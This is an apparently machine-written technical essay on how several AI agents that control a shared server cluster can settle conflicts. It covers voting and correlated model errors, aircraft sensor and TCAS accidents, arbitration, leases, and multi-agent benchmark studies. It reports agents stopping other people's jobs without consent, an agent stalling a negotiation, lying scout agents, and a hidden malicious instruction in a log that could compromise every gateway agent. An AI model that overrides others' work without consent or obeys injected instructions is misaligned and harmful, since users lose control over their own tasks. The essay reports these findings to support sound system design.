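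Six of the programs never failed, and the rest were right in more than 99% of tests. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 tests. This happened in 1,255 tests, and in two of those, eight programs failed. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's rounding. Programs from both universities shared faults, so using programmers at different universities did not prevent shared faults.

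Knight and Leveson caution that they studied one small problem, and that voting may still improve reliability, though by less than the theory predicts. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had described it incorrectly. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates required of systems on which lives depend.

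Cost used to limit the method, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and people are experimenting with them again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports substantial agreement between models on questions that both answered wrongly. In one test, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although there was no publicly stated link between them. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so a vote among better models will not necessarily be more reliable.

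Forecasting shows the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Among people, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3. When three forecasts have equally large errors and a correlation *r* between each pair, their average is as accurate as the average of 3 / (1 + 2*r*) independent forecasts. This equals 2.1 forecasts at a correlation of 0.2, which is typical of people, but only 1.2 at 0.77, so the second and third models add very little accuracy.

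A vote can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. Models that failed on a question gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote provided no way to identify which.

These results come from quizzes and forecasts, some with models that are now old, so they do not show how often a vote about server 7 would be wrong. A designer can measure that directly by running the agents on past incidents with known outcomes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) defines a suitable measure of shared errors, which is the share of answer pairs with at least one wrong answer in which both models give the same wrong answer.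 For two agents that each misjudge 10% of yes-or-no cases, independent errors would give 1% / 19%, or about 5%. If the agents act as a single agent in half of cases and err independently in the rest, the share is about 38%.

### The Perpignan crash

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. According to *Information Sheet I* from the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, the crew lost control while checking a protection that should have kept the aircraft from stalling. The protection depends on the angle of attack, the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wings lose lift.

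The aircraft had three sensors for this angle. According to the accident report, quoted at length in Albright's *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* (2016), workers had rinsed the aircraft three days earlier without covering the sensors, and water got into sensors 1 and 2. The water froze at cruising altitude, and the two sensors stuck within about two minutes of each other, at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. These were normal values for that stage of the flight, and the crew received no warning.

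About 40 minutes later, the captain slowed the aircraft at around 3,000 feet and waited for the protection to act. The protection could not act because the two stuck sensors still indicated a safe angle. Sensor 3 was working and triggered the stall warning at 99 knots. The crew tried to recover but failed, and the recordings end 62 seconds after the warning began.

Satcom Guru's *737 AoA and Redundancy* (2019) describes this as two failed sensors outvoting the good one. A report by Germany's accident investigators, BFU (2015), gives the rule for the closely related A321. The flight computers compare each sensor with the average of all three and reject one that differs by more than a set amount. As long as they accept sensors 1 and 2, they calculate with those two alone. Suppose the stuck sensors read 4 degrees and the true angle is 16. The average is 8, so the stuck sensors are off the average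 by 4 degrees and the working one by 8. Whenever two sensors agree on a wrong value, the correct one is twice as far from the average, so the rule rejects it first.

The BFU investigated a 2014 incident in which this happened to an A321 with 109 people on board. Two of the three sensors froze during the climb from Bilbao, and the computers rejected the one that still worked. This time the stuck values made a safe angle look dangerous, so the protection pushed the nose down and the aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet a minute. The captain levelled the aircraft but had to keep pulling on the stick until technicians on the ground looked at the three readings, suspected the two that agreed, and suggested switching off part of the system.

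The 2008 crash had other causes besides voting. The manufacturer's manual specified 14,000 feet for the low-speed check, but the crew improvised it at a much lower altitude. Flight Safety Foundation adds that the captain neither reduced thrust nor adjusted the trim by hand after the automatic trim had moved to full nose-up. The sensor logic still needed repair, and a US Department of Transportation rule required new flight computers that better detect when several sensors are blocked at once.

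One check on the aircraft did reveal the fault. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, another estimated it from the take-off weight and the fuel used, and a message appeared when the two estimates differed, but the crew did not notice it. The check worked because the second estimate used no angle sensor. Three security agents that all read the same login record share the weakness of the two frozen sensors, since one corrupted record can mislead all three. It would be better for one to read logins, another network traffic and the third changes to files. The gateway should also report a lone dissenting vote instead of discarding it, because the aircraft's stall warning came from the sensor in the minority.

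### Voters with different goals

If the cost, reliability and security agents vote on server 7, each votes for its own command and the result is a three-way tie. Voting on two options at a time does not solve the problem. Suppose the agents rank the options as follows:

- The cost agent prefers shutdown to isolation, and isolation to more traffic.
- The reliability agent prefers more traffic to shutdown, and shutdown to isolation, because it can restart a stopped server but not use an isolated one.
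- The security agent prefers isolation to more traffic, and more traffic to shutdown, which would erase the evidence.

Two of the three agents prefer shutdown to isolation, two prefer isolation to more traffic, and two prefer more traffic to shutdown. Whichever option the gateway introduces last will therefore win.

Averaging the commands can be worse than following either one. Suppose a vehicle has an obstacle straight ahead. One behaviour requests a turn of 20 degrees to the left, towards the goal, and another requests 20 degrees to the right, to follow the road. Either turn would avoid the obstacle, but their average is zero degrees, so the vehicle drives into the obstacle.

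*DAMN* (Rosenblatt, 1997) presents the Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation, in which each behaviour votes on every candidate action instead of sending one command. For steering, a vote ranges from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for). The arbiter multiplies each behaviour's votes by a weight for its importance, adds them up and chooses the action with the highest total. As a made-up example, the weights might be 0.2 for seeking the goal, 0.3 for following the road and 0.5 for avoiding obstacles.

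| Behaviour | Hard left | Soft left | Ahead | Soft right | Hard right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seek goal | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Follow road | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Avoid obstacles | 0.5 | 0.3 | −1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Weighted total | 0.09 | 0.23 | −0.30 | **0.37** | 0.21 |

The vehicle turns gently to the right. Driving straight ahead, which averaging would have chosen, has the lowest total. (The real arbiter also smooths the totals so that the vehicle can steer between the listed directions.)

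An agent that votes on every option can also express its second choice, which it cannot do with a single command. If the ballot for server 7 had a fourth option, the votes, with equal weights, might be as follows.

| Option | Cost | Reliability | Security | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down server 7 | 1.0 | −0.6 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Send it more traffic | −0.3 | 1.0 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| Isolate it now | −0.2 | −0.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
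| Start server 9, then isolate server 7 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | **0.6** |

No agent would have proposed the winning option as its own command. But the result depends heavily on which options are on the ballot. Without the fourth option, and with the reliability agent's votes counting double, "send it more traffic" would win with 0.9, despite the security agent's strong objection. The designer should therefore use the constraints from the hazard analysis to remove forbidden actions before the agents vote.

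DAMN sets the vehicle's speed differently. Each behaviour outputs its own maximum safe speed, and the arbiter uses the lowest, which satisfies all of them. The cluster could set the number of running servers in a similar way. Each agent would send the gateway the minimum it can accept, and the gateway would use the largest of these.

The behaviours in DAMN vote at different rates, some ten times a second and others once every ten seconds, and the arbiter adds up the latest vote from each. On the cluster, a vote from an agent that last checked server 7 ten minutes ago should expire.

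### Combining requests for a quantity

Averaging makes sense when every value between the requests is acceptable, as with a number of servers or a share of the traffic. But it rewards exaggeration. If three agents request 6, 8 and 13 servers, the average is 9. If the third agent exaggerates and requests 25, the average rises to 13, its original request. The median, or middle request, is 8 in both cases. But the median doesn't account for how much the result matters to each agent, and with only two agents it is the same as the average.

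*Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* compares three ways to reach a compromise between two agents that control diesel generators and batteries on a simulated power grid. Both agents ran on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. In the hour tested, the cost agent requested 0.6 megawatts from the generators and about 0.34 from the batteries. The resilience agent, which saves reserves for emergencies, requested that the generators be off and the batteries charge at about 0.34 megawatts. A plain average of these requests would have drawn 0.3 megawatts from the generators and left the batteries idle.

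In the first set-up, the agents exchanged offers directly. In another, a third agent acted as mediator and proposed compromises. The last replaced the mediator with a fixed formula. In each round *k*, agent *i* proposes a list of settings *x*<sub>i,k</sub>, and the formula calculates a weighted average of the proposals:

*c*<sub>k</sub> = Σ *w*<sub>i,k</sub> *x*<sub>i,k</sub> / Σ *w*<sub>i,k</sub>

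All weights are 1 in the opening round. After that,

*w*<sub>i,k</sub> = distance(*x*<sub>i,0</sub>, *c*<sub>k−1</sub>) / distance(*x*<sub>i,k</sub>, *c*<sub>k−1</sub>).

An agent's weight is the distance from its opening proposal to the last compromise, divided by the distance from its current proposal to that compromise. An agent's proposal therefore counts more as the agent moves it closer to the compromise.

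Suppose, to use rounder numbers, that the cost agent first proposes 600 kilowatts of diesel power and 400 from the batteries, while the resilience agent proposes no diesel power and charging the batteries at 400. The first compromise is 300 kilowatts of diesel and idle batteries, at a distance of 500 from each proposal. The cost agent then lowers its diesel request to 300 kilowatts, which puts it 400 from that compromise and gives it a weight of 500 / 400 = 1.25. The resilience agent gives up charging, which puts it 300 away and gives it a weight of 500 / 300 = 1.67. The new compromise is 129 kilowatts of diesel and 171 from the batteries. Equal weights would have given 150 and 200, so the resilience agent gained a little by conceding more.

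The researchers ran 20 trials of each method and scored each result from 0 (worst for an agent) to 1 (best). They described one randomly chosen trial per method in detail.

| Method | Average score, cost agent | Average score, resilience agent | Rounds in the trial described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 | 5 |
| Mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 | 9 |
| Fixed formula | 0.63 | 0.56 | No agreement in 10 |
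| Plain average | 0.50 | 0.50 | |

In the trial that ended without agreement, the cost agent kept requesting that the batteries discharge, and the resilience agent kept requesting that they charge. The resilience agent reduced its setting for how far it would move in each round from 0.3 to 0.02, so its requests never crossed from charging to discharging. After ten rounds, the system defaulted to the last weighted average. The formula is useful because it always produces a result, even one that an agent has rejected.

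All three methods did better than the plain average, though the mediator barely helped the cost agent. Direct negotiation gave results that could not be improved for one agent without harming the other, but they varied a lot from trial to trial and often favoured one side. The researchers conclude that more structure makes results more consistent and fairer but less efficient. The average scores fit the fairness claim poorly, because the gap between the two agents was widest with the mediator. However, the researchers measured fairness by the gap in each trial, which averages can hide.

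The test covered one hour on one grid, and the set-up encouraged agreement. The cost agent was told that it would lose its say in future if ten rounds passed without a deal. Both agents also had to open with their true preferences, which a software tool calculated for them. An agent free to choose its opening could exaggerate, which would pull the first average towards it and raise its later weight. The formula also works only for things that can be divided, such as traffic between servers, and not for yes-or-no decisions such as whether to isolate server 7.

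### Information that only one voter has

Agents with the same goal can also vote badly when each has only part of the evidence. In experiments by Anthropic, groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. The facts known to all four agents favored the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own, and these together favored the right one.

Groups running on Mythos 5 gave the right option a majority in about 85% of 400 trials, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on the other models. Four coin flips would produce a correct majority 31% of the time, counting a two-two tie as a failure, so most of these other groups did little or no better than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. The models could therefore evaluate the evidence, but the groups either failed to share it or disregarded it once most members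 seemed to agree.

In another study, reported by Dolan (2026) in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, AI agents reached consensus by adopting the popular view. Dolan also reports later work suggesting that this can lead agents to wrong answers. Quadir, in *More different when AI agents work together, study suggests*, describes a study in which groups built from the same model and doing the same task reached opposite outcomes only because one group was larger. A scheme tested with three voters therefore needs to be tested again before it runs with nine.

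For the cluster, this suggests that agents should share evidence before they vote. Each security agent could first send the gateway what it has found, such as the unfamiliar login, and then vote without seeing the other votes. If all the evidence fits into one agent's input, it may be better to let that agent decide without a vote.

### Ties and missing votes

An odd number of voters prevents ties only if there are two options and everyone votes. When a tie occurs, the gateway can apply the safe default or fall back on a fixed ranking. Repeating the vote is unlikely to help unless the agents have new information, and a scheme that waits for an agent to change its vote can deadlock.

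A quorum is the number of votes that must arrive before the result counts. Suppose each of three agents votes before the deadline 95% of the time, independently of the others. The gateway then has enough votes to proceed 99.3% of the time with a quorum of two, but only 85.7% of the time with a quorum of three.

A missing vote also changes the error rates. In the earlier example, stopping traffic to a server took two of three votes, and the error rate was 2.8% in each direction. If one agent crashes and the rule still requires two votes, both remaining agents must agree, so the scheme misses 19% of needed stops and stops traffic unnecessarily in 1% of the other cases. If the gateway instead lowers the requirement to one vote, the two figures swap. The designer should choose between these rules in advance for each type of command. One vote may be enough to isolate a server during a suspected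 intrusion, but a shutdown should wait for the missing agent.

The quorum should also be more than half of all voters, not just of those connected. Suppose a network fault splits five agents into groups of three and two. If each group could decide by its own majority, one might isolate server 7 while the other sent it traffic. With a quorum of three out of five, only the larger group can act.

### Voters that lie

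An agent may also give false information, because an intruder controls it or because lying helps it win. Anthropic tested how well agents cope with this by having an agent make a series of decisions, such as which route to take, from the reports of four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the agent that any scout might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted true reports. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Anthropic points out that making agents more sceptical would help here but would make them even more likely to ignore a lone agent with the decisive fact.

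If one trustworthy gateway counts the votes, 2*f* + 1 voters are enough to outvote *f* that send false votes, provided the others agree. The whole scheme then depends on that gateway. A company could avoid this by running several gateways that exchange votes and each reach a decision, but a faulty gateway can then send different votes to different partners. Suppose gateway A votes to isolate server 7, B votes to send it traffic, and C, which is faulty, sends each of them a vote that matches their own. If two matching votes are enough to act on, A isolates the server while B sends it customer traffic.

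A classical result from work on the Byzantine generals problem in distributed computing gives the number of participants needed when messages may be delayed for any length of time. Suppose there are *n* participants, of which up to *f* send false messages.

1. Liars may never answer, so each participant must be able to decide after *n* − *f* votes, including its own.
2. Any two groups of *n* − *f* participants have at least 2(*n* − *f*) − *n* = *n* − 2*f* members in common.
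3. Up to *f* of those common members may lie and vote differently in each group. To keep the groups from reaching opposite decisions, at least one common member must be honest, so *n* − 2*f* ≥ *f* + 1.

This gives *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1. Tolerating one gateway that sends false messages takes four gateways in total, three of which must agree, and tolerating two takes seven, five of which must agree. Besides overlap, the gateways need a protocol for moving on when the votes are split. Fewer gateways can be enough if messages always arrive by a known deadline and carry unforgeable signatures.

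The bound holds only if the designer has chosen *f* correctly, which is difficult with AI agents. Four gateways that each use an agent to judge commands can tolerate an intruder taking over one of them. But if all four agents run on the same model and read the same log file, one malicious instruction hidden in that file could compromise all four at once.

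## Giving one controller the authority to decide

Designers can name one controller to decide for all the others, permanently or for a set time. The system then doesn't have to wait for answers from several controllers, as it would with a vote. On the server cluster, that controller could be the reliability agent, or a fourth agent whose only job is to weigh the requests of the other three.

### Three forms of authority

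The company could replace its three agents with a single agent that has all three goals. This would prevent conflicting commands from different agents, but the single agent would still have to weigh cost against reliability and security.

Alternatively, the company could keep the three agents but let only one of them act. The other two would monitor the servers and send requests to that agent, and the gateway would block any commands from them.

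In the loosest arrangement, a lead agent directs the others, which keep their own powers. The lead can instruct the cost agent to leave server 7 running, but the cost agent can still shut the server down unless the gateway enforces that instruction.

These arrangements differ from fixed priority mainly in what happens while the top controller is silent.

| Arrangement | Who can change the servers | While the top controller is silent |
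|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority | Every agent | The highest-ranked active agent prevails |
| One agent does everything | That agent | The safe default applies |
| One agent acts, the others advise | That agent | Requests wait, and the safe default applies |
| One agent directs, the others act | Every agent | Each follows its last instruction or its own judgement |

Suppose the top agent spends ten minutes on another problem. Under fixed priority, the cost agent can shut down server 7 in the meantime. If only the top agent can act, the shutdown has to wait, which protects the evidence, but the reliability agent's request for another server has to wait too. Exclusive authority therefore suits commands that do more harm when wrong than when late.

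### One coordinator or a team of agents

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues tested all three arrangements with AI agents working for different people who share a resource. Their 77 scenarios cover four environments.

| Environment | Shared resource | Task | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | A budget of model output for one night | Finish the most important jobs of 4 to 16 researchers | 25 |
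| Merge queue | One or two test machines | Repair and merge four software changes before a release | 3 |
| Clinic | A full appointment calendar | Find same-day appointments for urgent patients | 24 |
| Personal assistant | A group order or booking | Respect one person's special request | 25 |

In every environment, the researchers compared a coordinator (one agent serving everyone) with two kinds of team in which each person had a separate agent. Agents could message each other in the peer-to-peer teams but not in the silent teams. In the first two environments, the researchers also tested a single agent working for one person who owned all the work.

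They used up to five models per environment: two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5), two from OpenAI (GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra) and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max. Most combinations had 20 runs per scenario. All the scenarios except the three for the merge queue form a benchmark called MAMUBench.

The API key environment most resembles the server cluster. In one scenario, four researchers had 92 jobs that needed 288 million tokens (short pieces of text that a model produces), but the budget was 100 million. One researcher needed results for an executive review on Monday, while another was willing to wait until Friday. Any agent could cancel any job. The score was the total value of the finished jobs as a percentage of the value the best possible plan would have achieved. The agents did not see each job's value and had to infer it from the researchers' messages.

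| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| Peer-to-peer team | 30% | 12% |
| Silent team | 7% | 2% |

The coordinator started with every controller's requests and had no competing controllers. The figures alone don't show which advantage mattered more.

In larger teams, lower scores were associated with fewer agents taking part, later starts and especially tokens spent on jobs that never finished. For example, if two jobs each need 60 tokens and the budget is 100, splitting it evenly finishes neither, but an agent with authority over both could finish one.

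As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. In 96% of the 16-agent runs with GPT-5.6-terra, no agent tried to do anything in the final third.

Some agents took authority that nobody had given them. Agents on the GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5's agents and never for Opus 5's. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a high total score does not rule out behaviour that users would object to. A Claude model judged whether the other agent had consented, and the researchers did not check its judgements against human ones.

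A coordinator also uses fewer tokens. In one pass through the benchmark with Opus 5, the peer-to-peer teams processed about 3.4 billion of the 5.4 billion tokens used across all the arrangements. But a coordinator needs access to everyone's requests, which is hard to arrange when the agents belong to different organisations.

### Adding a lead to the team

Paliskara and colleagues also gave the Claude teams a lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In one version, only the lead could change jobs. In the other, the lead had the final say but every agent kept its powers. Both versions beat the team without a lead at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points.

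A lead can therefore help even when nothing forces the other agents to obey it, though this may depend on the model. The Claude agents rarely interfered with one another even without a lead, and the researchers did not test a lead with the GPT or Qwen models, whose agents interfered far more often.

When the lead also had instructions to rank jobs strictly by value per token, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator. Teams of 16 did not, perhaps because the lead had to collect information from so many agents.

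The comparison with the coordinator is not quite fair. The researchers told every lead to put the budget where it would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, but only asked the coordinator to do its best for everyone. A coordinator with the same instructions might have matched the lead. The researchers also had to discard many of the Sonnet 5 runs after technical failures. These included 121 of the 200 four-person runs in which an exclusive lead ranked jobs by value.

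### When a stated order works as well as a lead

In the merge queue, peer-to-peer teams achieved 81% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, while the coordinators achieved 92% and 93%. Of the pairs of changes they merged, the teams merged the more valuable change first in 19% to 49%, compared with 97% to 100% for the coordinators.

The hardest scenario had one test machine and 105 minutes until the release, but the four changes needed 130 minutes of testing. The best plan was to drop the least valuable change and finish the other three.

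| Arrangement in the hardest scenario | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 79% | 79% |
| Peer-to-peer team | 65% | 55% |
| Lead without guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Lead, and everyone knows the release manager's order | 45% | 67% |
| The same, and the lead drops the last change at once | 95% | 96% |
| No lead, but the agents know the order | 97% | 67% |
| No lead, and the agents also have instructions to drop the last change | 83% | 95% |

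A lead without guidance made both teams perform worse. The large gains came when a person had already decided which changes mattered most and, for Sonnet 5, when the instructions also made clear that the least important one had to be dropped. Once those decisions were made, a team without a lead did about as well as a team with one. Each figure in the last four rows comes from only four or five runs, so differences such as the gap between 97% and 83% may be due to chance.

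A company that can rank its tasks in advance may therefore not need a lead. A lead is more useful when the ranking depends on facts discovered during the work, but the lead still needs clear instructions on how to rank the tasks.

### Results that fit the pattern less well

In the clinic, each caller had a separate agent, so a team had between 17 and 52 agents. To book an urgent patient, an agent had to take a routine patient's slot and then find the routine patient a new time. In half of the scenarios, the important facts were spread over several calls. In one, a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin calls only to move a routine test. His daughter later mentions to another agent that he has started an antibiotic, which means he needs the test today.

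The table shows how often the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient a new one.

| Model | Scattered facts: coordinator | Scattered facts: team | Facts in one call: coordinator | Facts in one call: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 84.6% | 70.2% | 83.3% | 71.1% |
| Sonnet 5 | 59.6% | 44.8% | 88.7% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 92.6% | 56.9% | 96.8% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 70.2% | 44.9% | 89.9% | 89.6% |
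| Qwen3.8-max | 76.3% | 67.9% | 92.1% | 82.5% |

When one call contained all the facts, three of the five teams came within about four points of their coordinator. For those models, most of the coordinator's advantage came from having the information in one place. Messages between agents did not reliably help. In directly comparable runs, Opus 5's silent teams succeeded 81.0% of the time and its peer-to-peer teams 69.5%, though the silent agents could still share information through notes on patients' records.

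Opus 5's teams often had the facts and failed to act on them. In 80% of the cases where they missed a patient whose facts were scattered, some agent had all the facts by the end of the run. Many agents booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment, although the clinic's rules allowed any agent to move one.

Better instructions solved most of this without a coordinator. The new instructions were to book urgent patients for the same day, act on what other callers had said, and make the booking before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5. The coordinators, which did not get these instructions, reached 84.3% and 74.2%. The researchers had chosen clinic scenarios that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could handle, so the original comparison may have favoured the coordinator.

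In the personal assistant environment, each group included one person with a special request. For example, a man with coeliac disease asked for two cheap side dishes so his colleagues could have proper meals within a $92 budget. Coordinators respected such requests about twice as often as peer-to-peer teams did.

The researchers reran failed team runs with a lead as the only agent able to place the order. The teams respected the request in 47.4% of these runs with Opus 5 and 29.4% with Sonnet 5, almost the same as without this change (45.5% and 30.3%). In the food orders, only the agent that opened the shared cart could place the order to begin with, so naming a lead only changed which agent had that power.

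Runs often failed because the agent placing the order had not yet received the message about the request. Someone had sent it in at least 94% of the runs that ended with an order, but it had reached the agent's input in only 47% to 67%. When the software blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages, the success rates in the reruns rose to 73.1% and 62.3%. A gateway could apply the same check on the server cluster and refuse a shutdown while the lead has an unread message from the security agent.

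### When the holder of authority fails

Under fixed priority, the next controller takes over as soon as the highest-priority one stops sending commands. Exclusive authority has to be handed over from one controller to another, and the handover can leave the system with no controller in charge or with two.

The usual solution is a lease, a grant of authority that expires unless the holder renews it. A small conventional program, the lease service, records who holds the lease and until when. If the holder crashes, the lease runs out and the service can grant it to another controller. The service doesn't have to find out whether the holder has crashed, is slow or has lost its network connection, a distinction that is often impossible to make from outside.

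If a lease lasts *L* seconds and the holder renews it every *R* seconds, the time left on it when the holder fails is between *L* − *R* and *L*. With a 30-second lease and a renewal every 10 seconds, the cluster has no controller in charge for 20 to 30 seconds after a crash, plus the time it takes to choose a successor. During this time the safe default applies, so no controller can stop a running server, but a simple script could still add capacity.

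A shorter lease speeds recovery but causes more unnecessary handovers. A language model that takes 40 seconds to decide would lose a 30-second lease every time unless a separate program renewed the lease. As with overrides in a layered system, that program has to check that the model is still working.

The designer can choose successors in advance, for example the reliability agent first and then the security agent. Alternatively, several small programs on different machines can elect a successor. Suppose there are five of these electors and a candidate needs three votes. Each election has a number, called a term, and each elector votes only once per term, so two candidates cannot both win the same election. If the votes split two, two and one, nobody wins, and the candidates try again in a new term after random delays, which make another split less likely.

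Elections of this kind usually check only that a candidate is running and has an up-to-date record of earlier decisions. The successor they select may therefore decide badly or be under an intruder's control.

Recording decisions matters more with AI agents than with conventional controllers, because an agent's plans and promises may exist only in the text it is working from, and a crash can erase that text. If the lead agent agrees to keep server 7 isolated until Friday and then crashes, its replacement needs to find that agreement in a shared log.

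### A 30-second lease and a 40-second pause

Suppose agent A holds the lease, renews it every 10 seconds, and then pauses for 40 seconds because its connection to the model hangs. The service can spare either server 4 or server 7, but not both.

| Time | Agent A | Lease service and agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Renews its lease | The service records that the lease runs until 30 s |
| 5 s | Decides to stop server 4, confirms that its lease is valid, then pauses | |
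| 30 s | Is still paused | A's lease expires |
| 32 s | Is still paused | The service grants the lease to B |
| 35 s | Is still paused | B isolates server 7 and relies on server 4 for capacity |
| 45 s | Resumes and sends its command to stop server 4 | B still holds the lease |

At 45 seconds, two agents are acting as the authority, even though the lease service has worked correctly throughout. Both decisions made sense when the agents made them, but together they overload the remaining servers.

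As with Amazon's plans, A could check its authority a second time and still send a command after that authority expires, so the devices need sequence numbers to refuse such commands. B should send its new number to every device before making its first decision, because a device without that number would still accept A's command.

The two-second wait before B takes over allows for small differences between clocks. A should also count its 30 seconds from when it sends the renewal request, not from when the reply arrives, so that it stops slightly early.

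With these settings, A can pause for up to 20 seconds without losing its lease, and any pause longer than 30 seconds outlasts it. A 40-second pause therefore ends 10 to 20 seconds after the lease expires (15 seconds in this example). A 60-second lease would have covered the pause, but a crash could then leave the cluster with no controller in charge for a minute. No fixed lease length is completely safe, because a longer pause is always possible.

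### The Überlingen collision

An event can also transfer authority from one controller to another. Everyone involved then has to notice the event and follow the same rule about who is now in charge. This went wrong in the collision mentioned at the start, which happened near Überlingen in southern Germany on the night of 1 July 2002 and killed all 71 people on board the two aircraft.

According to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were at the same altitude, about 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed at right angles. Both had the collision-avoidance system TCAS, which first warns the crew of nearby traffic and then, if the danger continues, issues a "resolution advisory", a command to climb or descend. The two systems coordinate so that one commands a climb and the other a descent.

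An air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft and noticed the danger late. He was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested. Technicians had switched the radar to a reduced mode that lacked the usual visual conflict warnings, and a telephone fault was taking up his time as he dealt with a third aircraft.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
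| 21:34:49 | The air traffic controller instructs the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 21:34:56 | The Tupolev's crew start to descend. At the same moment, TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The air traffic controller repeats his instruction |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent, but the air traffic controller does not hear them |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster |
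| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

A copilot with no official role on the Tupolev's flight pointed out twice that TCAS was commanding a climb. The first time, the pilot in command replied that the air traffic controller was guiding them down. The BFU believes that the crew would have followed TCAS if they had not already received an instruction to descend.

The air traffic controller's instruction came too late to keep the required distance between the aircraft, but the BFU concluded that the instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not also intervened.

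TCAS itself could not correct the situation. It could reverse its commands when a crew did the opposite, but only if the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in altitude. These two descended almost together and never met that condition.

### Why the rule was unclear

Several documents covered the conflict, but they were inconsistent. The Tupolev's operations manual described the air traffic controller's instructions as one of the most important means of avoiding a collision, but it also prohibited any manoeuvre opposite to a TCAS advisory. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean that air traffic control had priority. Procedures from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) left pilots free to use their own judgement.

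Under training guidance from 1997, which ICAO quoted in a later letter, a pilot should follow the advisory when it conflicts with an instruction. But the BFU found that this guidance did not match ICAO's main rules and partly contradicted them.

The air traffic controller also had no reliable way to find out that his authority had ended. ICAO's rules required him to stop giving an aircraft instructions about its path once its pilot reported a TCAS manoeuvre by radio. The Boeing's crew did not report theirs until 23 seconds after the advisory, partly because the frequency was busy, and he missed the report because the third aircraft called on another frequency at the same time.

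The same kind of conflict had nearly caused a collision in 2001. FlightGlobal reports that a Boeing 747 pilot who had been cleared to descend ignored an advisory to climb, while a DC-10 pilot followed an advisory to descend. The aircraft came within about 10 metres of each other and avoided a collision only because the pilots could see each other's planes. After investigating, Japan reversed its earlier advice and recommended that pilots follow the advisory.

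### The new rule and its limits

In October 2002, the BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow a TCAS advisory whether a contrary instruction comes before, during or after it. The Tupolev was already descending when its advisory came, so a rule that covered only instructions given during or after an advisory might have left the crew free to finish the descent.

ICAO (2003) reported that it had changed its requirements so that operations manuals had to cover the use of collision-avoidance systems from November 2003. Its revised procedures require pilots to follow an advisory even when it conflicts with an air traffic control instruction, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. Pilots need not follow an advisory if doing so would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall, wind shear or the ground take priority over it. UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory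 (RA)* contains the same basic rule as a legal requirement.

The rule fixes when authority passes from air traffic control to TCAS. Eurocontrol's *ACAS Bulletin 22* explains that pilots must obey air traffic control until TCAS issues an advisory, and must then follow the advisory immediately. Some pilots have switched too early, ignoring controllers' instructions because of a mere traffic warning or something they saw on the TCAS display.

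ICAO acknowledges that pilots sometimes ignore TCAS advisories or do the opposite. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has warned that crews may read some manuals as permission to disregard an advisory because of what they can see. In a near miss that Learmount compares to Überlingen, the pilot of a Boeing 767 followed an instruction to climb despite an advisory to descend, while the other aircraft climbed as TCAS commanded. They passed 400 feet apart vertically and half a kilometre apart horizontally.

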